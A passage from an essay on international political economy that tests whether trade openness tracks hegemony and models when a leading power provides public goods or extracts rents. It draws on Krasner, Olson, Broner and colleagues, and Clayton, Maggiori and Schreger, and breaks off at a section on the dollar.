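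Political representation also mattered inside the empire. Canada and India were both British possessions, and neither could have defeated Britain in a war over tariffs. When manufacturers in Sheffield complained about Canada's duties in 1859, the Canadian finance minister replied that taxation was a matter for the Canadian people and their legislature, and the British government accepted this. India had no elected legislature that could give the same reply to manufacturers in Lancashire.

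## Has openness risen and fallen with hegemony over two centuries?

Testing whether the world economy was more open when one state led it requires comparing long periods, using one measure of the leader's power and another of how freely goods moved. Britain's dealings with individual countries cannot settle the question. Political scientists have made these long-run comparisons since the 1970s, and their results depend heavily on the measures and dates they chose.

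### Krasner's six periods

In his 1976 article, Krasner expected openness to be greatest while a hegemon is rising, because open trade can later slow its growth. Capital and technology flow abroad along with goods, and competitors learn to build the same industries. Even a very large state therefore has to keep its technological lead to keep benefiting, and one that is losing that lead has reason to close its market.

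Krasner also expected a world of many small, highly developed states to be fairly open, even without a hegemon, because all of them would gain from trade and none would suffer more than the others if it stopped. He thought a few very large states at different levels of development were the least likely to open their markets.

He measured power by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and foreign investment, each time comparing the leading state with its nearest competitor. He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much advanced countries traded within their own blocs of less developed countries.

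| Period | Leading power | Openness | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Tariffs fell and trade grew relative to income | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Tariffs rose and trade fell modestly relative to income | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Tariffs changed little and trade grew relative to income | No |
| 1918–1939 | United States, the strongest economy | Tariffs rose and trade fell relative to income | No |
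| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Tariffs fell and trade recovered | Yes |
| 1960–early 1970s | United States, declining | Tariffs fell and trade grew relative to income | No |

The theory fits three of six periods, some of them only loosely. In 1880 Britain's share of world trade was more than twice that of any other country, but its economy was only about four-fifths the size of America's. Postwar trade grew relative to income mainly after 1960, when American power was already declining by Krasner's own dating. Krasner was also surprised to find that trade within regional blocs was more concentrated in 1954 than in 1938.

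The interwar years are the hardest case for the theory. The American economy was 3.2 times as large as the next largest in 1928 and 3.15 times as large in 1950, yet world trade closed between the wars and opened after the Second World War. Other measures help explain the difference. America's lead over the next country in world trade grew from 26 per cent in 1928 to 44 per cent in 1950, and its foreign investment rose from about one and a half times its nearest rival's in the 1920s to more than seven times in the early 1950s. Krasner left open whether the United States had been strong enough to open the system between the wars, but he was sure that its governments had hardly tried.

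Krasner explained the periods that don't fit the theory by arguing that trade policy changes late, usually after a disaster. The potato famine prompted the repeal of the Corn Laws, and the United States began to lead only after six years of world war. Once a government has adopted a policy, the groups that benefit from it grow stronger and defend it. Free trade enriched the bankers of the City of London and weakened British farmers, who might otherwise have pressed for tariffs. In the United States, a century of protection had the opposite effect. Congressional committees settled disputes between industries by raising everyone's duties, until a 1934 law gave the president more power over tariffs. Krasner suggested a simpler cause for the growth of trade between 1900 and 1913, which was a burst of European lending abroad that paid for exports.

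This account of British and American politics is convincing, but it makes the theory much harder to test. British power peaked around 1880, but Britain did not definitively abandon free trade until 1932. If policy can lag behind power by half a century, a record of only 150 years can hardly contradict the theory.

### Trade after America's peak

Krasner returned to the question with Michael Webb in 1989, when the founders' forecasts of closure were about fifteen years old. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of the OECD countries' combined output had fallen from 57.7 per cent in 1953 to 39.8 per cent in 1986. Nearly all of the fall came before 1970. World trade kept growing faster than output throughout:

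| Years | Growth of trade, per cent a year | Growth of output, per cent a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1953 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1.20 |
| 1954–1959 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.26 |
| 1960–1969 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 1.45 |
| 1970–1979 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.40 |
| 1980–1987 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.38 |

Trade outpaced output by a wider margin after 1960 than in the 1950s, when American dominance was greatest. Finance opened even faster than trade. International bank credit grew about 26 per cent a year, from 12 billion dollars in 1964 to 1,485 billion in 1985, while world output in money terms grew about 10 per cent a year.

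Some evidence pointed the other way. Governments had replaced tariffs with quotas and other barriers, which covered 6 per cent of American manufactured imports in 1980 and 13 per cent in 1983. Growth was slower than before 1970, and exchange rates and oil prices were less stable. Webb and Krasner still concluded that the world economy had performed too well for the theory to be right, if the theory is that stability requires a hegemon and if the United States was no longer one.

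Scholars considered several ways to rescue the theory. The United States might still have been a hegemon, since its economy remained far larger than any other. Its decline might have had delayed effects, but nobody had studied such delays systematically. Kindleberger's version mainly concerned crises, and in the early 1980s the United States had kept its market open and made emergency loans to indebted developing countries. Keohane's work on institutions offered an explanation from outside the theory.

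Webb and Krasner preferred the security version of the theory because postwar liberalisation took place inside the American-led bloc. That fits the decades they studied, but the Cold War cannot have been essential to openness. *Globalization without a US Hegemon* (Trebesch 2026) describes the post-Cold War period as perhaps the clearest example of integration under a hegemon, because firms could build supply chains across continents, expecting the rules to last.

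### Looking beyond a single leader

Comparing periods leaves out the differences between countries at the same date. In *Tariff Protection in Developed and Developing Countries* (1983), John Conybeare compared national tariffs both across countries and over time, and found little evidence that hegemony explained their level. In any given year, all countries trade under the same hegemon, or under none. If one taxes imports at 5 per cent and another at 40, the difference has to come from something else, such as their level of development or their need for customs revenue.

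The theory is about the system as a whole, so this does not refute it. A hegemon could lower tariffs in every country without changing the differences between countries. But when those differences are large, a few countries changing policy for domestic reasons can look like a worldwide trend.

The political scientist Edward Mansfield found that trade was highest when power was either widely spread or highly concentrated, and lowest in between. In *Power, Trade, and War* (1994) and an earlier article, he compared world exports relative to output with an index of how unequally the major powers shared economic and military resources, from the mid-nineteenth century to the 1960s. Because the relationship was U-shaped, he questioned the assumption that more concentrated power always means more trade.

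Optimal tariff theory helps explain this pattern. Small states gain little from tariffs, while several large states each have reason to impose them. A single dominant state may refrain from imposing them for the reasons Gowa gave.

Mansfield's result contradicts the simple claim that openness rises and falls with hegemony. It fits Krasner's full theory better, which also predicted openness among many small states and closure among a few large ones. It implies that a leader's decline may first reduce trade and later, if power spreads far enough, help to restore it. The index measures power across the whole system, so it cannot show what any particular leader did.

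### How a large market draws others in

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on hegemony and openness has made few recent advances, partly because it lacked formal models. The paper offers one, and a revised version (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2026) keeps its main results. In the model, each country has its own preferred policies, such as technical standards, tax systems, currencies and property law. Two countries trade more when their policies are similar, because a product or contract valid in one is more likely to be valid in the other.

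The model arranges countries around a circle with a circumference of 1, so the greatest distance between two countries is one half. A country's position is its preferred policy, and the country loses α for each unit of distance between that policy and the one it adopts. Each unit of distance between two countries' adopted policies removes a fraction β of the goods they could trade, and T is the gain from trading a good. The small countries have a combined size of 1, and the hegemon has size η.

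Suppose every country starts with its preferred policy. A small country that moves toward the hegemon's policy comes closer to some small countries and moves away from equally many others, so those effects cancel out. What remains is easier trade with the hegemon, worth ηβT for each unit of distance. The country stays where it is if this is no more than α. With k standing for α/βT, the cost of an unwelcome policy relative to the trade it brings, the fragmented world can last when:

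η ≤ k

Now suppose everyone has adopted the hegemon's policy. A country that goes back to its own policy moves away from the hegemon and from all the other countries too, so it loses (1 + η)βT for each unit. The globalised world can therefore last when:

η ≥ k − 1

Between these two limits either outcome is possible, and what each country does depends on what it expects the others to do. Setting k at 1.5 for illustration gives these results:

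| Hegemon's share of the world economy | Possible outcome | Small countries worse off in a globalised world |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | Fragmented only | 57 per cent |
| 33 per cent | Either | 50 per cent |
| 43 per cent | Either | 33 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Either | None |
| More than 60 per cent | Globalised only | None |

With these numbers, globalisation would raise total welfare whenever the hegemon had more than 20 per cent of the world economy, but it can last only once the hegemon has a third. A country that adopts the common policy makes trade easier for its partners as well as for itself, but it ignores their gain when it decides, so too few countries adopt the policy.

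The countries whose preferences are furthest from the hegemon's lose from the move to a globalised world. A country gains only if its distance d from the hegemon is less than 1/[4(k − η)]. When the hegemon has a third of the world economy, half of the small countries gain and half lose. Their gains and losses cancel out exactly, so the hegemon receives the whole of the world's net gain.

Countries may adopt a hegemon's policy even when they lose from it. If the hegemon has 43 per cent of the world economy, the most distant country loses when everyone adopts the hegemon's policy, but would lose twice as much if it alone refused. The hegemon has made no threat and collected no payment. Other countries' decisions have made refusal more harmful. A weak state can therefore be worse off under a leader that is neither coercive nor extractive in the usual sense, and its consent is weak evidence that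 it has benefited.

### Why threats come from leaders of middling size

Broner and colleagues then let the hegemon threaten to stop trading with any country that does not fully adopt its policy. The threat also covers countries that trade with the holdouts, so no country can avoid it by trading through a third. Small countries must choose between trading with the hegemon's bloc and trading with the countries outside it.

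A threat gives the hegemon perfect alignment with the countries that join and no trade at all with the rest. Without one, it trades with everybody, though on less convenient terms if the world stays fragmented. Let μ be the share of small countries it expects to join under threat, and p the probability that they would all have aligned anyway. The threat is worthwhile when:

μ > p + (1 − p)(1 − β/4)

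The term β/4 appears because the average country in a fragmented world is a quarter of the circle away from the hegemon. If β is 1, the hegemon needs more than 75 per cent of the small countries to join when there is no chance of voluntary alignment, and more than 87.5 per cent when there is an even chance.

In the model, a small hegemon cannot attract many countries, because most would rather keep trading with one another. A very large one doesn't need to threaten, since countries adopt its policies anyway. Threats are most likely from hegemons between these extremes. They let a hegemon create a globalised world while it is still too small to do so otherwise. Sometimes this happens too early, when distant countries lose more than everyone else gains, which never occurs without threats.

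The result is less general than the rest of the theory because, when several outcomes are possible, the range of sizes at which threats are worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is. The economists illustrate this by treating all the outcomes as equally likely.

A more serious limitation is that the hegemon in this model wants only alignment. It cannot use a tariff to lower the price of its imports, and it doesn't ask anyone for money. The model therefore leaves out Conybeare's reason for expecting a dominant state to be protectionist, as well as the main reason a very large leader might keep making threats after everyone had adopted its rules. The model explains coercion aimed at changing other countries' policies well, but it does not show that the largest leaders would not be tempted to collect rents.

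### When a rival appears

A second large country may strengthen the globalised world or break it up. If its preferences are close to the incumbent's, the two together attract other countries much as a single larger hegemon would. Broner and colleagues suggest that the growth of the United States during the Pax Britannica had this effect. This is hard to reconcile with Krasner's evidence that American tariffs stayed high and American trade did not grow relative to the economy during the nineteenth century.

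If the rival's preferences are as different as possible and k is again 1.5, the rival prefers to join a globalised world only if the incumbent is larger than all the small countries combined. Suppose the incumbent has 37.5 per cent of the world economy and the small countries have half. A rival with just over 12.5 per cent can break up the globalised world by keeping its own policies, because the remaining countries no longer gain enough from staying together.

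The incumbent can delay this with threats. While the rival is fairly small, it needs access to the incumbent's bloc, so it accepts policies it dislikes. Once it is large enough to attract its own followers, it leaves. The incumbent's bloc then shrinks, and if the rival keeps growing, the incumbent eventually stops making threats because they exclude too many customers.

The incumbent and its closest allies lose the most from such a break-up because the old rules suited them best, while the countries nearest to the rival gain slightly. The incumbent therefore has a selfish reason to make its order attractive to a rising power, though in the model it can offer only access to its market, not a compromise on policy.

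### Two centuries of treaties

To test the theory, Broner and colleagues collected 76,849 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. They measured how closely two countries' policies were aligned by the number of treaties both had signed.

| Years | Treaties between two countries | Treaties among several countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1917 | 8,373 | 1,381 | 9,754 |
| 1918–1944 | 4,902 | 363 | 5,265 |
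| 1945–2020 | 57,565 | 4,265 | 61,830 |

Most of the treaties after 1918 come from the registers of the League of Nations and the United Nations, whose members had to record the agreements they signed. The economists used a language model to sort all the treaties into 22 subjects based on their titles and descriptions. It classified 46,325 as economic, on matters such as trade, taxation and transport.

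Powerful countries signed a disproportionate number of treaties, and other countries shifted their treaty-making toward rising powers. South American states turned from Britain to the United States in the late nineteenth century, and developing countries turned from the Soviet Union to the United States near the end of the Cold War. In recent decades, much of the world has shifted from the United States toward China.

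The economists also compared trade between pairs of countries, allowing for tariffs, trade agreements and other differences. Pairs that signed more treaties traded more, in both the historical and the modern data, and this held for non-economic as well as economic treaties. Treaty-making tended to rise before trade did, as in Eastern Europe after 1990. Broner and colleagues also report that countries aligned with the same hegemon trade more with one another. In the 2025 version, they trade more than the treaties between them would predict, which supports the model's central idea that alignment with a leader also connects its followers to one another.

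These comparisons use far more evidence than six periods can provide, and pairs of countries in the same year share the same wars and shipping technology. They still do not prove that treaties cause trade, because governments may sign treaties with countries they already expect to trade with more. The findings also fit poorly with those of Accominotti and Flandreau, who found no noticeable increase in total trade from the commercial treaties of the 1860s.

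Treaty counts also have weaknesses as a measure of alignment. They give an agreement signed under naval threat the same weight as a voluntary one, and the database omits the 821 treaties that colonies signed, so it is little help in judging how much nineteenth-century alignment Britain obtained by force. The economists supplemented the international registers with British, American and Chinese collections, which added more than 5,000 treaties for the years after 1945. This may exaggerate the leading powers' share, because the economists did not search every smaller country's archives in the same way.

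Treaty-making has also fallen since the early 2000s, proportionally about as much as it did in each world war. This may be a sign of fragmentation, but it may also be because governments had already settled many of the matters that treaties cover.

### Two hegemons and two world wars

Worldwide, the long-run evidence still consists of two hegemonic eras and the gap between them. If each of these three eras had been open or closed at random, with equal odds, the sequence of open, closed and open would have had a one-in-eight chance of occurring. Annual trade figures describe these eras in more detail but add no new hegemons.

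The result also depends on the dates of hegemony, which are uncertain. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein placed British hegemony between 1815 and 1873 and American hegemony between 1945 and 1967, while many economists treat each as lasting several decades longer. The rapid growth of global trade in the 1990s supports the theory if the United States was still a hegemon, but counts against it if American hegemony had ended by 1970.

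Technology is another possible explanation for the two great expansions of trade. Steamships, railways and the telegraph spread during the first, and container ships and computers during the second. Trebesch replies that technology has continued to advance in recent years while globalisation has stalled, so politics must matter too. This argument is partly persuasive, but new technology doesn't necessarily reduce trade costs at a steady rate. Container shipping may already have delivered most of its savings. Cheaper transport can also lead to protectionism, as it did in the 1870s, when railways brought American grain to European markets and several governments raised tariffs to keep it out.

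The effects of war are even harder to separate from those of hegemony. The First World War weakened Britain, but it would probably have reduced trade even if British power had survived. The war created new states in central Europe that wanted to be self-sufficient, and the Russian Revolution took a large economy out of the Western trading system. Countries in Latin America and the British dominions had built industries to replace wartime imports, and afterwards protected them with tariffs. The Second World War then both left the United States dominant and gave governments that were ready to rebuild trade an opportunity to do so.

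## What makes a leading power provide rather than extract?

Two hegemonic eras are too few to show why a leading power provides in one case and extracts in another. Economists have instead asked what a purely self-interested power would gain from providing or extracting, starting with rulers and their subjects.

### The bandit who stays

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people in his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and defeated the large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred a man who robbed them continuously to bandits who soon left.

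A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so people who expect him produce little. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can instead take a regular share of what people produce. He collects more in the long run if he leaves them enough to make working and saving worthwhile, and he gains from paying for order and other public goods that raise the income he taxes. Olson called this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest".

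How much a ruler provides depends on his share of any increase in income. If he collects a third, he will spend on public goods until the last dollar spent raises income by three dollars. Further spending would still benefit his subjects, but he would get back less than he spent. He also raises taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue by shrinking the economy.

In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a democratic majority that earns market income takes less in taxes than an autocrat, because high taxes reduce the majority's own wages and profits as well as the revenue it collects. If the majority earns a large enough share of all income, it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

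Olson thought the phrase "predatory state" was misleading, even for autocracies. He compared the settled ruler to a rancher, who waters and protects his cattle for his own profit, rather than to a wolf.

### From subjects to foreign states

Foreign states can escape a leading power's control more easily than its own subjects can, by trading with other countries or producing more at home. The leading power also benefits from their prosperity without taxing them, because richer countries buy more of its goods and sell it better goods.

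A simple model, offered only as an illustration, combines these two differences with McGuire and Olson's argument. Let foreign output within the leader's reach be 1 when it takes nothing. If the leader takes a share t, through tariffs, fees or concessions worth money, other states withdraw and this output falls to 1 − kt. A high k means that they have good alternatives. The leader also gains m from each unit of the output through ordinary trade, so its total gain is:

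(m + t)(1 − kt)

A higher t brings in more from each unit but leaves fewer units. The gain is largest when:

t = 1/(2k) − m/2

| Ease of withdrawal, k | Gain from trade, m | Share taken, t | Output within reach | Leader's gain | What others keep of that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
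| 2 | 0.4 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.855 |

When m is 0.4, making withdrawal twice as easy cuts the leader's best rate of extraction from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. At that lower rate the leader gains 0.405, barely more than the 0.40 it would gain by taking nothing. The optimal tariff likewise falls as foreign sellers find better alternatives.

If m is greater than 1/k, the best t is negative, so the leader gains by paying other states to stay. With k at 2 and m at 0.6, it would pay them 5 per cent of their output. Such a leader would count as benevolent even though it cares only about its own income.

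The model overstates other states' losses because it leaves out what they earn from the output they move elsewhere. It also leaves out what the leader's order is worth to those states, and whether a take of 30 per cent is extractive depends on that value.

### Providing and taking together

A leader that taxes other states has more reason to supply them with public goods. Suppose foreign output is 100 when the leader takes nothing, k is 1 and m is 0.4. The leader could spend 4.5 on naval patrols that would raise foreign output by a tenth.

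| | Leader takes nothing | Leader takes 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain without patrols | 40 | 49 |
| Leader's gain with patrols, before their cost | 44 | 53.9 |
| Value of the patrols to the leader | 4 | 4.9 |
| Does it pay 4.5 for them? | No | Yes |
| What others keep | 100 | 53.9 |

Only the leader that takes 30 per cent supplies the patrols. Other states then keep 53.9, which is more than the 49 they would keep if it taxed them and sent no patrols, but less than the 100 they would keep under a leader that did neither. Evidence that a great power keeps sea lanes safe is therefore not enough to show that it is benevolent, because that also depends on what it charges.

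The others could have had the patrols without the tax if they had been able to organise a contribution. The patrols are worth 10 to them when the leader takes nothing, so they could easily pay the missing 0.5.

A leader can also harm others without taxing them. Scholars in this tradition use the term "malevolent" for leadership that leaves others worse off. In *Leading Questions*, Pahre uses formal models to work out when leadership benefits or damages the international economy, starting with a simple model of collective action and then adding leadership and security concerns. Stone and colleagues note that Pahre treats a hegemon's power to shape the rules as the power to move first.

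Moving first can help a leader free ride. In the earlier example of three states and a good that any two of them can provide, the largest can credibly announce that it will not contribute and leave the other two to provide the good. If all three must contribute, the same announcement prevents the good from being provided. A state that wants the good therefore has reason to lead by contributing when the others cannot provide it alone.

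### Threats that create something

No court can reliably enforce debts and contracts across borders, especially between governments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace a hegemon's economic power to its ability to fill this gap with joint threats, in which it threatens to punish a foreign firm or government in several relationships for breaking its word in any one of them.

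For example, suppose a government would gain 10 by defaulting on a foreign loan and lose only future loans worth 6 to it, so nobody lends to it. It also buys goods on credit from suppliers in the lenders' country. It pays them, because it would gain 2 by cheating them but lose future trade worth 9. If the leader arranges for lenders and suppliers to cut off the government together when it cheats either of them, it would gain 12 even by cheating both, but lose 15. It would therefore repay a loan, so lenders can trust it.

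The threat has made a useful loan possible. Because it also leaves the government with 3 more to lose than to gain from cheating, the leader can demand up to 3 in money or political concessions, provided the loan is worth at least as much to the government. Clayton and colleagues apply this reasoning to China's Belt and Road Initiative, an official lending programme that ties loans to trade. The programme can increase how much developing countries can borrow, and it lets China ask for concessions in return.

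A government or firm that refuses such an offer keeps its earlier arrangements, so it accepts only if it expects to gain, but others may still lose. When the United States pressed European firms to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, each firm considered only its own costs. But Huawei's technology is more useful when more firms adopt it, so each withdrawal made it less attractive in countries that Washington could not pressure directly. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon adds value to the world economy as an enforcer, but destroys some by demanding payments and steering other countries' activities in its own favour.

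### Threats to take something away

A leader can also threaten to withdraw a service that others already depend on. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) illustrates this with banks that use American financial services. A bank that refuses Washington's demands loses access and has to rely on a domestic alternative. Washington can therefore demand the whole difference between what the bank earns with access and what it would earn using the alternative.

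The leader can widen this difference by improving its own services or by making the alternatives worse, and in the model it does both. It encourages banks everywhere to use one global payment system, which benefits all of them because payment systems work better with more users. It also discourages banks from using domestic systems, even where a planner concerned with the whole world would want those systems to grow.

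Low prices can serve the same purpose. A country with market power could raise its income by charging more for its exports, but if it sells them cheaply, foreign competitors may never grow large enough to replace it. Clayton and colleagues give this as a reason China might subsidise manufactured exports. Customers benefit from the low prices at first but have fewer alternatives if China later makes demands.

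Power of this kind grows much faster than market share. If a leader controls a share ω of a country's imports of some product, withholding that share multiplies the price of the imports as a group by:

[1/(1 − ω)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods and other services, which gives the following results:

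| Share the leader controls | Rise in the price of imported finance | Rise in the price of other imports |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.15 times |
| 85% | 11 times | 1.46 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.82 times |

A competitor that wins a tenth of the market from a near-monopolist therefore reduces the near-monopolist's power by much more than a tenth. These price rises apply only to imports, so a country with good domestic suppliers loses less.

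Clayton and colleagues used 2019 trade data to estimate what countries would lose if the United States or China cut them off. China's power came almost entirely from manufactured goods, while finance was an important source of American power. The United States and allies including Japan, Britain and the euro area together often controlled more than 80 or 90 per cent of a country's imported financial services.

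The estimates depend on values of σ that are hard to measure. They also assume that the allies would join an American threat, so the strongest threat the United States can make depends partly on the cooperation of countries it might want to threaten.

### The cost of collecting

Coercion also has costs, such as inspecting cargoes and tracing payments. To include them in the illustrative model, let a be the part of the take that remains after enforcement. The leader's best rate becomes:

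t = 1/(2k) − m/(2a)

When k is 1 and m is 0.4, a leader that keeps everything it collects takes 30 per cent of foreign output. It takes 10 per cent if enforcement uses up half of what it collects, and nothing if enforcement uses up 60 per cent. Enforcement costs reduce the share it takes only because the leader also gains from trade. If m were zero, it would take half of foreign output whatever enforcement cost, as long as some money was left over.

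Carrying out a threat can harm a leading power more than making it, as Britain found when it blockaded Buenos Aires. Excluding one small bank from a payment system does the leading power almost no harm, so the threat is easy to believe.

A leader may therefore prefer to threaten companies rather than their governments. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points to another advantage. A company complies if it would lose less by complying than by refusing, even when the leader gains far more than the company loses. A government is more likely to consider the effect on its whole country, but it can influence companies that the leader cannot reach. The best mix of targets depends on whether the advantage of threatening companies or that of threatening governments is greater.

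### Why weaker states withdraw in advance

Countries that expect pressure can prepare for it. Suppose a country gains 10 a year from using the leader's payment system. Its own system would give it 7 if its banks used it regularly, but only 4 if they moved most of their business to the leader's. Once they have moved, the leader can demand 6 and leave the country with 4. A government that foresees this keeps its banks on its own system and gets 7. The leader gets nothing, and the country forgoes the extra 3 from the better system.

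In the basic version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country chooses to stop using the leader's system entirely, and all of them end up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others. Each withdrawal makes the system less useful to the remaining countries and gives them more reason to leave, a process Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop".

Countries withdraw completely when the leader is assumed to take the entire gain. In the more general version, they only tend to move away from what the leader controls. They may not need to move far, because a near-monopolist's power falls quickly when it loses a little of its market. A government could get much of the protection it wants by supporting another supplier of a few critical inputs and continuing to trade freely in everything else.

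Early evidence from payments fits this partial picture. Kikuchi and Liu (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence*, report that after Western governments cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments, some of those banks started using China's alternative. By June 2022 the Chinese system had 1,341 participating banks, compared with more than 11,000 members of SWIFT. These totals are weak evidence of how well the Chinese system could replace SWIFT in an emergency.

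### The leader's time horizon

New payment systems and supply chains take years to build, so a leader can often take a great deal before others withdraw. Olson described the same temptation for a ruler who cares only about the next year and so behaves like a roving bandit. He gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and by refusing to repay his debts.

Suppose that foreign output does not fall until the year after the leader starts taking, and that the leader has to choose one rate and keep it. Let D be the weight it gives to all later years together, with the present year counted as 1. Its best rate is then:

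t = 1/(2k) − m/2 + 1/(2kD)

With k at 2 and m at 0.4, a leader takes about 8 per cent if it gives the future nine times as much weight as the present, and 30 per cent if it weighs them equally. Better alternatives abroad therefore do little to protect other countries from an impatient leader if those countries need a long time to use them.

Olson accepted that elected politicians may have even shorter time horizons than the typical autocrat. He argued that long-term investment is still safe in a stable democracy because independent courts protect property and contracts whoever is in office. Foreign governments rarely have comparable protection against a leading power's trade and financial policies.

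### When a leader gains by tying its hands

In the payment example, the leader could have done better by limiting its demands. If it had promised to take only 2 of the country's 10, and the country had believed it, the country would have joined and kept 8 instead of 7, and the leader would have received 2 instead of nothing. Any limit below 3 would have made both sides better off.

Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this for a leader that commits to taking a small enough share of what others gain from its network. They suggest that organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can provide this commitment. Economists more often compare these organisations to a benevolent planner acting for the whole world. In the model, a selfish hegemon values even rules that restrict only itself, because they keep other countries dependent on it.

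The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made a broader argument for self-restraint in *After Victory* (2001). The winner of a major war has unusual power that will probably decline. It can dominate the other states, leave them to themselves or build an order that they will accept, which Ikenberry called strategic restraint. By accepting limits on its power, the winner gives weaker states a reason to cooperate and needs less force to keep them in line. The order's rules may also continue to serve its interests after it has lost its lead.

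Ikenberry considered the order built after 1945 the most developed example. Alliances tied American forces to Europe, which made it harder for the United States to abandon its partners. The open American political system also let officials from partner countries lobby in Washington. Both features made American promises more believable.

But a state powerful enough to build an institution may also be able to ignore its rules. In August 1971 President Nixon broke the central promise of the Bretton Woods system by ceasing to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. He also put a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports, which he lifted in December after other countries agreed to raise the value of their currencies. The United States remained the most powerful member of the International Monetary Fund throughout. Olson saw the same weakness in an autocrat's promises, which no court or other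 power in the country can enforce.

The payment example shows when a promise might hold. Once the country has joined and its own system has run down, the leader can break its promise and take 6 instead of 2. Suppose the country needs a year to rebuild its system and then leaves for good. With d again standing for the value of next year's gain compared with this year's, the leader gains by keeping its word when:

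2/(1 − d) ≥ 6

That requires d to be at least 0.67. If rebuilding takes three years, the leader can take 6 three times, and d must be at least about 0.87. The promise is therefore least reliable where other countries depend most on the leader. A country that keeps a modest alternative running can leave sooner, which makes the leader easier to trust.

Expecting to decline can make a leading power more restrained or less. Ikenberry thought it would encourage the leader to establish rules that would protect it later. Olson's argument suggests that the leader may instead take what it can while it still can. A declining power has reason to choose restraint only if it believes others will keep following the rules when it can no longer enforce them.

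### A rival that makes allies valuable

A strong rival gives weaker states another power to turn to, which raises k in the illustrative model. It can also raise m, because an ally's prosperity then contributes to the leader's security as well as its trade. With k at 2, raising m from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the leader from taking 5 per cent to paying 5 per cent. Marshall aid and American tolerance of European trade barriers fit this pattern.

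Prosperity in a hostile country has the opposite effect. If each unit of that country's output makes the leader feel 0.2 worse off, m is −0.2. With k at 1, the leader would take 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from a country whose prosperity did not matter to it. A rival can therefore make the same leader more generous to some states and harsher to others.

Kikuchi and Liu model two superpowers competing for members. Each offers a club good, such as a payment system or a development bank, and decides how closely the good will match its own political preferences. Each prefers a perfect match, but a compromise attracts more members to share the cost. Suppose a superpower gets a benefit of 1 from its ideal version and pays 0.6 because few countries join. If a compromise reduces the benefit to 0.8 but attracts enough members to cut the superpower's cost to 0.3, its net gain rises from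 0.4 to 0.5.

Neither superpower in this model can threaten anyone, and each small country can join only one club. Real competition is more coercive. Armstrong and Quah (2023), in *Economics for the Global Economic Order*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China is reducing the supply of international order, partly because both have pressed other countries to take sides. Each also supplies global public goods only up to the level that suits itself. But Armstrong and Quah argue that smaller states need not accept whatever the great powers offer, because smaller states' demand for order also affects how much of it there is.

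A rival therefore helps weaker states most while they can still deal with both powers. If each power excludes countries that trade with the other, those countries lose the alternative that made the leader court them. Rivalry may also lead to more threats. Broner and colleagues find that leaders of middling size are the most likely to make threats, and competition between two large powers may leave each of them about that size.

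### Who decides at home

The groups that choose a leading state's policy may have a much smaller stake in foreign prosperity than the country as a whole does. According to Olson, a group that receives a share of national income will keep redistributing income to itself until the last dollar it gains costs the country one dollar divided by that share. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until each additional dollar it wins costs society at least a hundred dollars.

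The same reasoning applies to income from abroad. Suppose an industry receives all the money that the leader takes from foreign countries but has no share in the wider gains from trade, so its m is zero. If k is 2, the industry wants the leader to take 25 per cent, while the best rate for the whole country, with m at 0.4, is 5 per cent.

| | Take of 5 per cent | Take of 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
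| Industry's income | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| Income of everyone else in the leading state | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Total for the leading state | 0.405 | 0.325 |

If the industry secures the higher rate, the leading state loses a fifth of its gain and ends up worse off than if it had taken nothing. Its government may still choose that rate if the industry lobbies hard and the losses are spread thinly among exporters and consumers. Extraction on this scale can therefore be a sign that the state has failed to pursue its national interest.

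Better representation at home would solve only part of the problem. A government that answers to exporters and consumers will consider the trade they stand to lose, but it has no electoral reason to consider what foreigners lose. In McGuire and Olson's model, a majority stops redistributing when it earns a large enough share of the income it could tax. Voters in a leading state receive only a small share of the income earned abroad, so even a government that represents all of them may gain by taking some of the rest.

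## Is the United States now sharing costs or extracting rents?

Since early 2025 the American government has openly asked other countries to pay for the order it leads. President Trump's administration raised tariffs on almost every trading partner, then lowered some of them in return for investment, purchases or political concessions. It has also pressed allies to spend more on defence. Officials describe this as burden-sharing, while Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, calls it predation. Judging between the two descriptions requires at least a rough estimate of what the United States already gained from leading, what its leadership is worth to other countries, and what they now give in return.

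### What the dollar earns and what it costs

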